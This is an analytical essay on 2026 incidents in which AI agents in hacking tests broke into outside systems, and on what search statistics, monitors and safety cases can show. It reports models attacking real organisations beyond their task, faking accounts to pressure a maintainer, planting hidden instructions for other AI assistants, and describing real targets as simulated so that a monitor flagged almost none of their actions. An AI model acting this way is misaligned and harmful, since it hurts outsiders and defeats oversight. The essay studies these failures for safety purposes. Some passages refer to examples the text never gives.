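Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate its own tests. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some passwords and keys found among the agents' files,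 and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised from this exchange that both companies were investigating the same incident.

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. They resemble the near misses on the Space Shuttle, where the people in charge saw damage and kept flying. The alert of 27 June was only weak evidence that something had gone wrong, because a hacking test normally produces unusual network activity. The observation in late May was much stronger evidence, since a properly contained test should never reach forbidden parts of the internet. A count of confirmed break-ins would have stayed at zero until July.

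### Whether the victims noticed

Hugging Face is the only victim known to have noticed the intrusion. When Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected anything. It was still trying to reach the third. Google says it contacted the organisations whose systems its model had entered.

In one of Anthropic's cases, a Claude model put a malicious software package on a public site from which programmers install code, and 15 real systems ran it. The site's security software removed the package within an hour, but Anthropic discovered its model's role only by searching its own transcripts. At Hugging Face, too, detecting the attack was not enough to reveal who was behind it.

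This makes the earlier lack of reports almost worthless as evidence of safety. Suppose that in June 2026 someone thought it 50% likely that an AI company's model had broken into an outside system during a test. If such a break-in had a 5% chance of becoming public by then, the lack of any report should have lowered their estimate only to about 49%.

### Anthropic's three searches

Anthropic already had evidence of these incidents in its test transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Such a sample was unlikely to reveal the incidents. The first full search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the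 six. If none of the 1,000 contained a break-in, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of 3 in 1,000 on the rate of break-ins, about 70 times the actual rate.

The first search began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It covered the runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it found three incidents within a day. Four of the six runs involved the same exercise and the same victim.

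In August, Anthropic's staff were collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, when they found a set that the July search had missed. The runs in this set had also had internet access. A search of them revealed the fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside system in January. The July search could not have found this incident, however carefully the transcripts were read, because it did not include this set.

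Anthropic then ran a much larger search, covering about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. A filter selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

### How much the large scan can rule out

How reassuring the large scan's result is depends on its *sensitivity*, the detection probability for a single incident. The four incidents that Anthropic already knew about provide a small test of it. If the scan finds each incident independently with probability s, it finds all four with probability s⁴. Taking 5% as the limit of acceptable surprise:

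s⁴ = 0.05

s = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47

Finding four out of four incidents therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the scan's sensitivity is above about 47%. At 47%, the scan would have a 53% chance of missing one further incident and a 28% chance of missing both if there were two. Counting all seven runs instead of the four incidents would raise the lower limit to 65%, but the four runs against the same company were too alike to count as separate trials.

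For a best estimate instead of a worst case, suppose that every sensitivity from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely at first. After a search has found some of the known incidents, the chance that it would find another like them is:

(number found + 1) ÷ (number known + 2)

The table applies this to someone who thought it 50% likely that exactly one more such incident was hidden in Anthropic's records.

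| State of the search | Known incidents found | Chance of finding another | Probability that another exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 23 July | no search | close to 0 | about 50% |
| July search, judged in hindsight | 3 of 4 | 67% | 25% |
| Large scan, best estimate | 4 of 4 | 83% | 14% |
| Large scan, lower limit | 4 of 4 | 47% | 35% |

Finding no further incidents became stronger evidence as the searches improved. In June it meant almost nothing, but by September it was fairly good evidence that Anthropic's records did not contain many more break-ins of this kind.

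This reasoning holds only if the four incidents were a fair test of the scan. If Anthropic's engineers adjusted the scan until it caught those four, catching them is not evidence that it would catch a fifth. Someone who began with no view of the scan's sensitivity would still put it at 50% on average, and the probability of a further incident would be 33% instead of 14%.

A better test would be to plant staged incidents among the transcripts without telling the people who built the scan. If the scan found all 50 of 50 planted incidents, its sensitivity would be above 94% with 95% confidence. Anthropic has already built simulated versions of the incidents to test newer models, so it could probably do this. Reading a random sample of the transcripts that the first filter discarded would help much less. If 3,000 of them contained no incidents, there could still be about 470,000 among the 472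 million discarded, by the rule of three.

A sensitivity of 94% for planted copies would apply only to incidents that resemble those copies. All four known incidents happened in hacking tests built by one partner, and the first filter looked for internet addresses, so the scan may be much worse at finding harm that leaves different traces. The scan also did not settle whether milder cases exist. A separate review of Anthropic's recent internal tests found several faulty configurations that models had used, although none led to a break-in to an outside system.

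AI reviewers may also miss the worst cases. Anthropic tested another monitor, which checks transcripts afterwards for sabotage and reckless behaviour, on the malicious package incident, the one that concerns the company most. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions of the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning kept describing the real internet as a simulation. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The large scan did find this incident, but it also relied on an AI model to review transcripts, and similar reasoning could have misled it elsewhere.

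In a security update on 31 August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, and promised a fuller account. This is somewhat reassuring, but METR had no known incidents to check the scan against, so the scan's sensitivity is harder to judge than that of Anthropic's.

### Tests with the safeguards off

The companies reply that the conditions were unusual. OpenAI points out that its models ran without the safeguards it uses in public products, and that the model behind most of the activity was a research prototype it did not intend to release. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. Claude had been told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic later replayed its first three incidents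 and found that the safeguards against hacking on one of its public models would have blocked all of them.

The reply is right that a model told to hack something, with some safeguards off, is a poor guide to how the same model behaves when someone asks it for help with a spreadsheet. But the reply doesn't explain why the incidents took so long to find. Monitoring the tests mattered more with those safeguards off, and Anthropic says its security work had overlooked the tests.

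Anthropic has also withdrawn part of its first explanation. In September it concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed, based only on what Claude had said. It now blames both the misconfiguration and the models' behaviour.

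Anthropic's checks before release had not warned of behaviour this severe because they never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. When Anthropic built one afterwards, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. At the 80% rate, two runs before release would have had a 96% chance of revealing the problem.

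Critics think OpenAI in particular has drawn too comfortable a lesson. Three days after the announcement, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described executives at AI companies pressing for a fuller account, and OpenAI promised a technical report. After it appeared, Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic. He also complained that the report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees'. The second complaint is easier to verify and matters more for detection. Without the employees' reasoning, outsiders cannot tell whether letting the test continue on 27 June was a reasonable response to a weak alert or a sign that staff had grown used to such alerts.

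### Outside investigations and duties to report

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a 91-page analysis of the OpenAI incident on 26 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the break-in but not the warnings in May and June or the days when OpenAI worked out what had happened. The analysis is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved, but it is not enough to judge how well OpenAI was watching them.

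Anthropic has agreed to a wider investigation. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who are free to share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers had received the same access to internal systems as employees. METR had apparently published no findings on Anthropic's incidents by early December.

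For now, the public mostly depends on companies choosing to disclose. Google knew about its incidents for about seven weeks before confirming them, and confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google felt the incidents did not require public disclosure. Google's model stopped once it recognised that the companies were real, which makes the incidents less alarming. But anyone who took Google's silence in August to mean that its tests had gone better than its rivals' would have been wrong.

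The law so far does little to make companies report such incidents. The European Union requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* suggests that the rules may not cover the internal OpenAI model that carried out most of that breach. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. It mainly covers events that injure or kill someone or sharply raise the risk of a catastrophe, so it probably doesn't apply to most of these break-ins.

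California's 15-day deadline also runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. Even if the law had covered Anthropic's January break-in, the deadline would not have started running until August. Only a duty to search test records could have started it sooner.

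## Language models in public use: what the record so far shows

More than a billion people use language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to answer questions, write, and carry out tasks with software tools. Some language models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, but public use has caused no catastrophe.

People were warning about language models before these products existed. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write a few passable paragraphs, because it feared that people would use it for fake news and spam. It released the full version that November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Since then the models have become far more capable, and some researchers have warned that AI could eventually kill everyone. No disaster on anything like that scale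 has occurred in the four years since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

### Who argues from the quiet years

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues explicitly from the absence of observed harm. He is responding to two 2025 publications, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which both expect AI to become far more intelligent than people and escape human control. The mathematician I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. El Louadi objects that nobody has observed sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness or lethal misalignment (a system pursuing aims its makers did not intend) in the 60 years since, and concludes that this absence "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism".

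El Louadi is right about which way the evidence should shift our beliefs, but he shouldn't count all 60 years. For most of that time no machine could have begun to redesign itself, so there was no exposure to the risk. *AI 2027* also placed its decisive events in 2027 and later, so it predicted a quiet 2025 as much as he did.

The political scientist John Mueller relies on a longer record in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026). He recalls a British prime minister who predicted after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau declared that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* adds the famines predicted in the 1960s, and calls alarm about AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong.

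In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to world-changing technologies such as electricity and the internet, rather than to a separate species. They expect organisations to adopt it slowly, and to trust a system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. Their argument rests on more than the lack of observed harm so far, but it assumes that good behaviour in small matters predicts good behaviour in large ones.

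### What four quiet years rule out

If the yearly chance of a catastrophe from public use had been constant since ChatGPT's launch, these would be the chances of seeing none:

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance of four years without one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 20% | 41% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 1% | 96% |

The record is good evidence against the view that models like those released so far would probably cause a catastrophe within a year or two, but very weak evidence against the view that the risk is 1% a year.

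Counting queries instead of years gives a very low upper limit on the risk per query, but it doesn't lower the limit on the risk for the coming year. Language models answer billions of queries a day, so users send a trillion in about a year. By the rule of three, a trillion queries without a catastrophe put the risk below 3 in a trillion per query. But users will send another trillion within the next year, and if the risk were at that limit, we should expect three catastrophes among them. Having more users lowers the limit per query, but those users will also send more queries in the coming year, so the limit for the year stays the same.

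Most conversations also provide no opportunity for the harm in question to occur. A billion people asking for recipes and help with spreadsheets cannot show what happens when a skilled group tries to use a model to make a biological weapon. Even if 20 serious attempts of that kind had all failed, the underlying success rate could still be as high as 14%.

Some of the more modest predictions of harm failed. Before the 2024 elections, many people expected AI-made fakes to overwhelm voters. Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 cases of AI-made political content from that year and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They also judged that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. This was a fair test, because journalists and researchers were looking for fakes and would have noticed a flood of them. However, the result applies only to the tools and habits of 2024.

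### Forecasting answers too rare to see in a test

A company that tests a model on 1,000 prompts and finds no dangerous answers has learned little about how the model will behave when it answers billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to learn more from the same 1,000 prompts.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has some probability of producing a harmful answer. The researchers call this its *elicitation probability*. It can be so small that a tester who tries the prompt once will almost certainly see a refusal. Researchers can still estimate it by sampling many answers. For a specific harmful answer, they can instead calculate the probability the model assigns to those words.

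The riskiest prompts matter most, and a larger set of prompts will usually contain a riskier one. Write p(n) for the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches, which is a forecast for the riskiest of n prompts. Jones and his co-authors found that it approximately follows a power law:

−log p(n) = C × n^(−k)

They fit the constants C and k to the ten riskiest prompts in a small test, then extend the curve to larger numbers. In logarithms to base 10, the left-hand side is 4 for a chance of 1 in 10,000 and 2 for a chance of 1 in 100. Suppose that it halves whenever the number of prompts rises tenfold:

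| Number of prompts | Chance that the riskiest one draws a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how there can be warning signs even when a test produces no failures. A tester who tried 1,000 of these prompts once each would very probably see nothing wrong, but measuring the elicitation probabilities would show that they were rising. Similarly, NASA could have learned from the burned seals by asking how close each safe flight had come to failure.

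The researchers tried the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tested, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. They also gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and forecast how likely the worst of them was to make it choose a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error in this test was about 5 percentage points, but multiple-choice answers may not predict what a model does in practice.

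Even when no single prompt was very risky, the small chances could add up to a high probability that at least one answer would be harmful. But the method assumes that the prompts in testing and public use come from the same source, and people who want a harmful answer change their prompts when the first ones fail. The researchers also checked forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the number of prompts they had tested, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase.

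### Harm that builds up over many conversations

Testing single answers could not detect a harm that arises only from months of use. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who read it alone would find nothing to report, but together the replies could make the person more isolated.

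Even if the person did become more isolated, it would be hard to show that the chatbot was the cause, because lonely people may be more likely to use one. Li and colleagues therefore want companies to follow users over time before claiming that sustained use is safe, though they do not claim that it is harmful.

The evidence so far is mixed, and the studies are short. Li's group cites research in which AI companions temporarily reduced loneliness after use, over the course of a week. In another study, people who talked to a flattering chatbot for three weeks became less satisfied with their interactions with other people. A four-week randomised study of about 1,000 people compared different ways of talking to a chatbot and found no significant effect on wellbeing. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse wellbeing, but the chatbot may not have been the cause.

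That four-week study compared three kinds of interaction, with roughly 330 people in each group, and was better at detecting large effects than small ones. If one kind had made people lonelier by a tenth of a standard deviation, a simple comparison of two groups would have had only about a 25% chance of detecting it. Across a billion people, a shift that small would push about six million more past a level of loneliness that only 2.3% had reached before. Since everyone in the study used a chatbot, it also could not show how using one compares with not using one.

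Leaded petrol posed a similar problem, but researchers studying chatbots can still ask volunteers to stop using them for a year and compare those volunteers with people who continue. This will become harder as schools and employers build the models into more of their work.

The public record on language models shows no catastrophe so far, but it does include serious accusations of harm to individuals. Several families have sued chatbot makers over the suicides of relatives who had confided in a chatbot. The courts will have to decide how far the chatbots were to blame.

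### When safeguards keep the record clean

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was highly capable at hacking. Models that Anthropic later released to the public, such as Claude Fable 5, have filters against hacking. Other companies also filter requests, so the public record mostly covers the monitored use of models with added safeguards.

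Suppose an unfiltered model would cause an average of three disasters a year. Without filters, a year with no disasters would have only a 5% chance, so seeing one would be strong evidence that the model is less dangerous than supposed. But if filters stop 95% of the disasters, the average falls to 0.15, and a year with no disasters has an 86% chance even though the model itself is just as dangerous. Such a year is therefore good evidence that the model is safe enough with its filters, but poor evidence about the model alone.

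Filters may be the reason nothing has gone wrong, which matters when someone cites the lack of harm as grounds for removing them. Similarly, if OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 in 2019 gave people time to prepare, it helped produce the lack of misuse that later made the caution look excessive. This is unlikely, since the model was too weak to do much damage, but nobody can settle the question from the absence of recorded misuse alone.

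Anyone can download open-weight models and remove their safeguards. These models have caused no catastrophe either, which is evidence about the risk from unfiltered models of similar ability. This evidence is partial because the strongest models are not available in this form.

### The attack in the British government's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, runs hacking tests on models with some filters off, as the AI companies do. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one hacking exercise on several models. In ten of those runs, a model acted without permission against real people and organisations on the open internet.

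Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to its own Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 of the runs. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, which was its standard practice at the time, whereas Anthropic's other incidents resulted from a faulty connection.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a stranger's software project so that it would reach anyone who installed the software. It created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the change, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. AISI (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

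Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation to find out whether this was an honest mistake. During long tasks, models periodically write a summary of their work and continue from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

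With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

The model gave poor reasons for doubting that the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers on the question, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the person was fake, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it cited the correct date, which was in 2026. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary confusion would probably have produced some errors in the other direction. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning"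 and suspect that training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks, but they had no access to the training data to confirm it.

Anthropic deployed Mythos 5 in June. If the replay is a fair guide, weeks of normal use had not shown what the model would do with a hard hacking task, an internet connection and no filter.

### What older models show about newer ones

El Louadi argues that AI has improved smoothly, with no sudden jump that would suggest a machine improving itself. Even if that were right, harm need not grow as smoothly as ability. Chlorine in the stratosphere rose steadily, but the ozone hole appeared only after it passed a threshold.

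AISI's researchers measured how often eight models would attack an outsider. They wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target, and recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody else:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
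| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |

GPT-5.5 made no such attempt in 500 runs. By the rule of three, that puts its rate below 0.6% in exercises like these, with 95% confidence. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked at more than ten times that limit, and GPT-6 Astra at more than 50 times. The 500 runs were decent evidence about GPT-5.5 but did not reliably predict how the next model would behave.

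The models' written reasoning suggests why they sometimes held back. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, and seldom mentioned the harm it might do. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 usually gave the same kind of reason. If a model holds back only because it cannot carry out an attack, we should expect a more capable model to go further.

More capable models do not always behave worse. Anthropic's later models attacked far less than Mythos 5, and Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because an attack would be harmful or outside the task. The comparison also has flaws. Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs, so its true attack rate may be higher. GPT-6 Astra usually said that the results it received were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet.

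### Systems that can recognise a test

From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in America with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. They would have passed any number of laboratory tests. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess by using instruments in cars driven on ordinary roads, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015.

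The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described a more general version of the problem in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An unsafe but intelligent AI would behave well under observation, because people would shut it down or retrain it if it didn't. A safe AI would also behave well, so the likelihood ratio is close to one, and years of good behaviour are almost no evidence of safety. Bostrom imagined people concluding from decades of falling accident rates that smarter AIs are safer.

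Bostrom argues only that the absence of observed harm is no evidence against a patient plot, whereas Earl Warren treated it as a sign of one. It is still evidence against clumsy deceivers, and the misbehaviour researchers have found so far looks clumsy. Mythos 5 attacked people in a test while AISI was recording every step, which a model with a careful plan to win trust first would be unlikely to do. This is some evidence that Mythos 5 had no such plan.

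How much a clean test is worth depends on how often the model recognises it. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it does not suspect a test, and suspects one in a share r of the runs. Then:

runs that count = total runs × (1 − r)

Opus 5.5 did not try to deliver malicious code in any of its 300 runs. If it never recognised the test, the rule of three puts its rate of such attempts below 1%. If it recognised the test 90% of the time, only 30 runs count, and the upper limit rises to 10%. At 99%, only three runs count, and the limit is 63%. A test that models sometimes recognise can therefore still be useful if they fail to recognise it in enough runs.

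Järviniemi and colleagues searched the models' reasoning for signs that they recognized the test. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs, though the model identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Anthropic's newer models, which attacked least, mentioned the possibility much more often. Their better results could come from better values, better recognition of tests, or both, and the researchers say they cannot tell which. El Louadi's evidence has the same weakness because it relies on measured failure rates that have fallen year after year.

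OpenAI found signs of the opposite mistake, a model treating real work as a simulation, in 0.76% of its internal coding traffic. AISI's researchers therefore recommend that testers take misbehaviour seriously even when the model's output includes a claim that nothing is real. That seems right, because a model that would do harm in a simulation, and sometimes mistakes real work for one, could do harm in real work too.

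### Whether past false alarms make this one false

Someone who predicts catastrophe has to explain why so many earlier predictions failed. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, exhausted resources, overpopulation and global warming, none of which has destroyed civilisation. Failed predictions are relevant evidence because they show that intelligent people easily persuade themselves that the end is near.

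How much earlier failed alarms count as evidence depends on how confident the alarmists were. If ten earlier alarms had each had a 50% chance of being right, the chance that all ten would fail is about 0.1%. If each had had a 10% chance, it is about 35%. The failed alarms therefore discredit people like Morgenthau, who thought that nothing could prevent disaster, much more than they discredit someone who puts the risk from AI at 10%.

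People often object that the list has survivorship bias, and it does, because nobody would be left to add a correct prediction of human extinction. But survival is still evidence, as the example of the two guns showed. The calculation above counts it correctly by using the probability that all ten alarms would prove false.

The better objection to such lists is that their compilers choose the alarms that failed. Lucy Deane was right about asbestos dust, Yandell Henderson was right that leaded petrol would spread before the government noticed its harm, and Molina and Rowland were right about CFCs. None of them predicted the end of the world. Warnings that AI will help criminals or make people lonelier are of this more limited kind, so the failure of apocalyptic predictions is little reason to dismiss them.

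Some predicted harms also failed to occur because people heeded the warnings. Mueller himself approves of the argument, made in a New York Times editorial, that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If restraint helped to prevent nuclear war, the absence of such a war doesn't show that the weapons were harmless, and it is a poor reason to restrain AI less.

### Whether anything could refute the worry

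Mueller criticizes forecasts of a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years. If humanity survives that decade, he writes, the forecasters will be able to boast that they were "90 percent right".

He is right that one quiet decade would barely test such a forecast. Someone who began by thinking a 10% risk and no risk equally likely should still give the 10% figure a 47% chance afterwards. But a single forecast of a 10% chance of rain is just as hard to test, and we judge weather forecasters by their many other forecasts. People who worry about AI can likewise make predictions about smaller events that would happen sooner. Their worry would be empty only if they refused to name any observation that would reduce it.

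These observations would separate the hypotheses better than another quiet year:

| What to examine | Would make danger less likely | Would make danger more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Models in tests they cannot tell from real work | They stay within their task | They attack outsiders |
| Logs of public use | A search finds planted incidents and no real ones | It finds harmful acts that no user requested |
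| Each new generation of models | Harmful acts become rarer and test recognition does not rise | Harmful acts become more common |
| Models' reasons for holding back | The act would be harmful or forbidden | The act would be difficult |
| Year-long trials of companions | Users do as well as people without them | Users become lonelier |

Some of these results are already available, and they differ between models. Mythos 5 did badly on both the simulated attacks and its reasons for holding back, while Opus 5 did well on both. Companies have searched the records of their own tests, but searching public conversations would cover far more people and raise harder privacy questions.

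Sceptics should also say what evidence would count against their view. El Louadi does so in effect, because he lists what nobody had seen by November 2025, including sustained self-improvement and strategic misalignment. If researchers observe these, his own argument will count against him. In the AISI incident, a model invented people to put pressure on a stranger. This is closer to strategy than anything he described, though it is not the superhuman misalignment he had in mind.

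### What a safety case adds

A *safety case* is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Britain has required one for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator has to explain what could go wrong and why its precautions are sufficient, so a long period without an accident is not enough.

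In 2024 Joshua Clymer and three co-authors described four arguments an AI company could make for a model's safety: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it can be trusted not to cause one even though it could, and credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. GPT-5.5's 500 clean runs fit the argument from inability, which a company would have to make again for each stronger model. A year without observed harm from a filtered product supports the argument from controls, but only until the company weakens the filters. Neither record is good evidence that a model can be trusted without such controls.

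A safety case also makes hidden assumptions easier to find. Suppose a company writes that its filter misses 1 harmful act in 100 and its monitor misses 1 in 10, so only 1 in 1,000 escapes both. This calculation assumes that the two fail independently, but they may fail together, as separately written programs can. A model that describes a real target as simulated could mislead both, and then as many as 1 in 100 harmful acts could escape. A reviewer who sees the calculation can spot the assumption and ask for a test of the two together, but couldn't find it in a statement that there have been no incidents.

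But people can write a safety case carelessly, especially when a good record has already convinced them that the technology is safe. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the aircraft's recent safety case was full of errors, and concluded that a competent one would have revealed dangers that had been in the design for decades. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.
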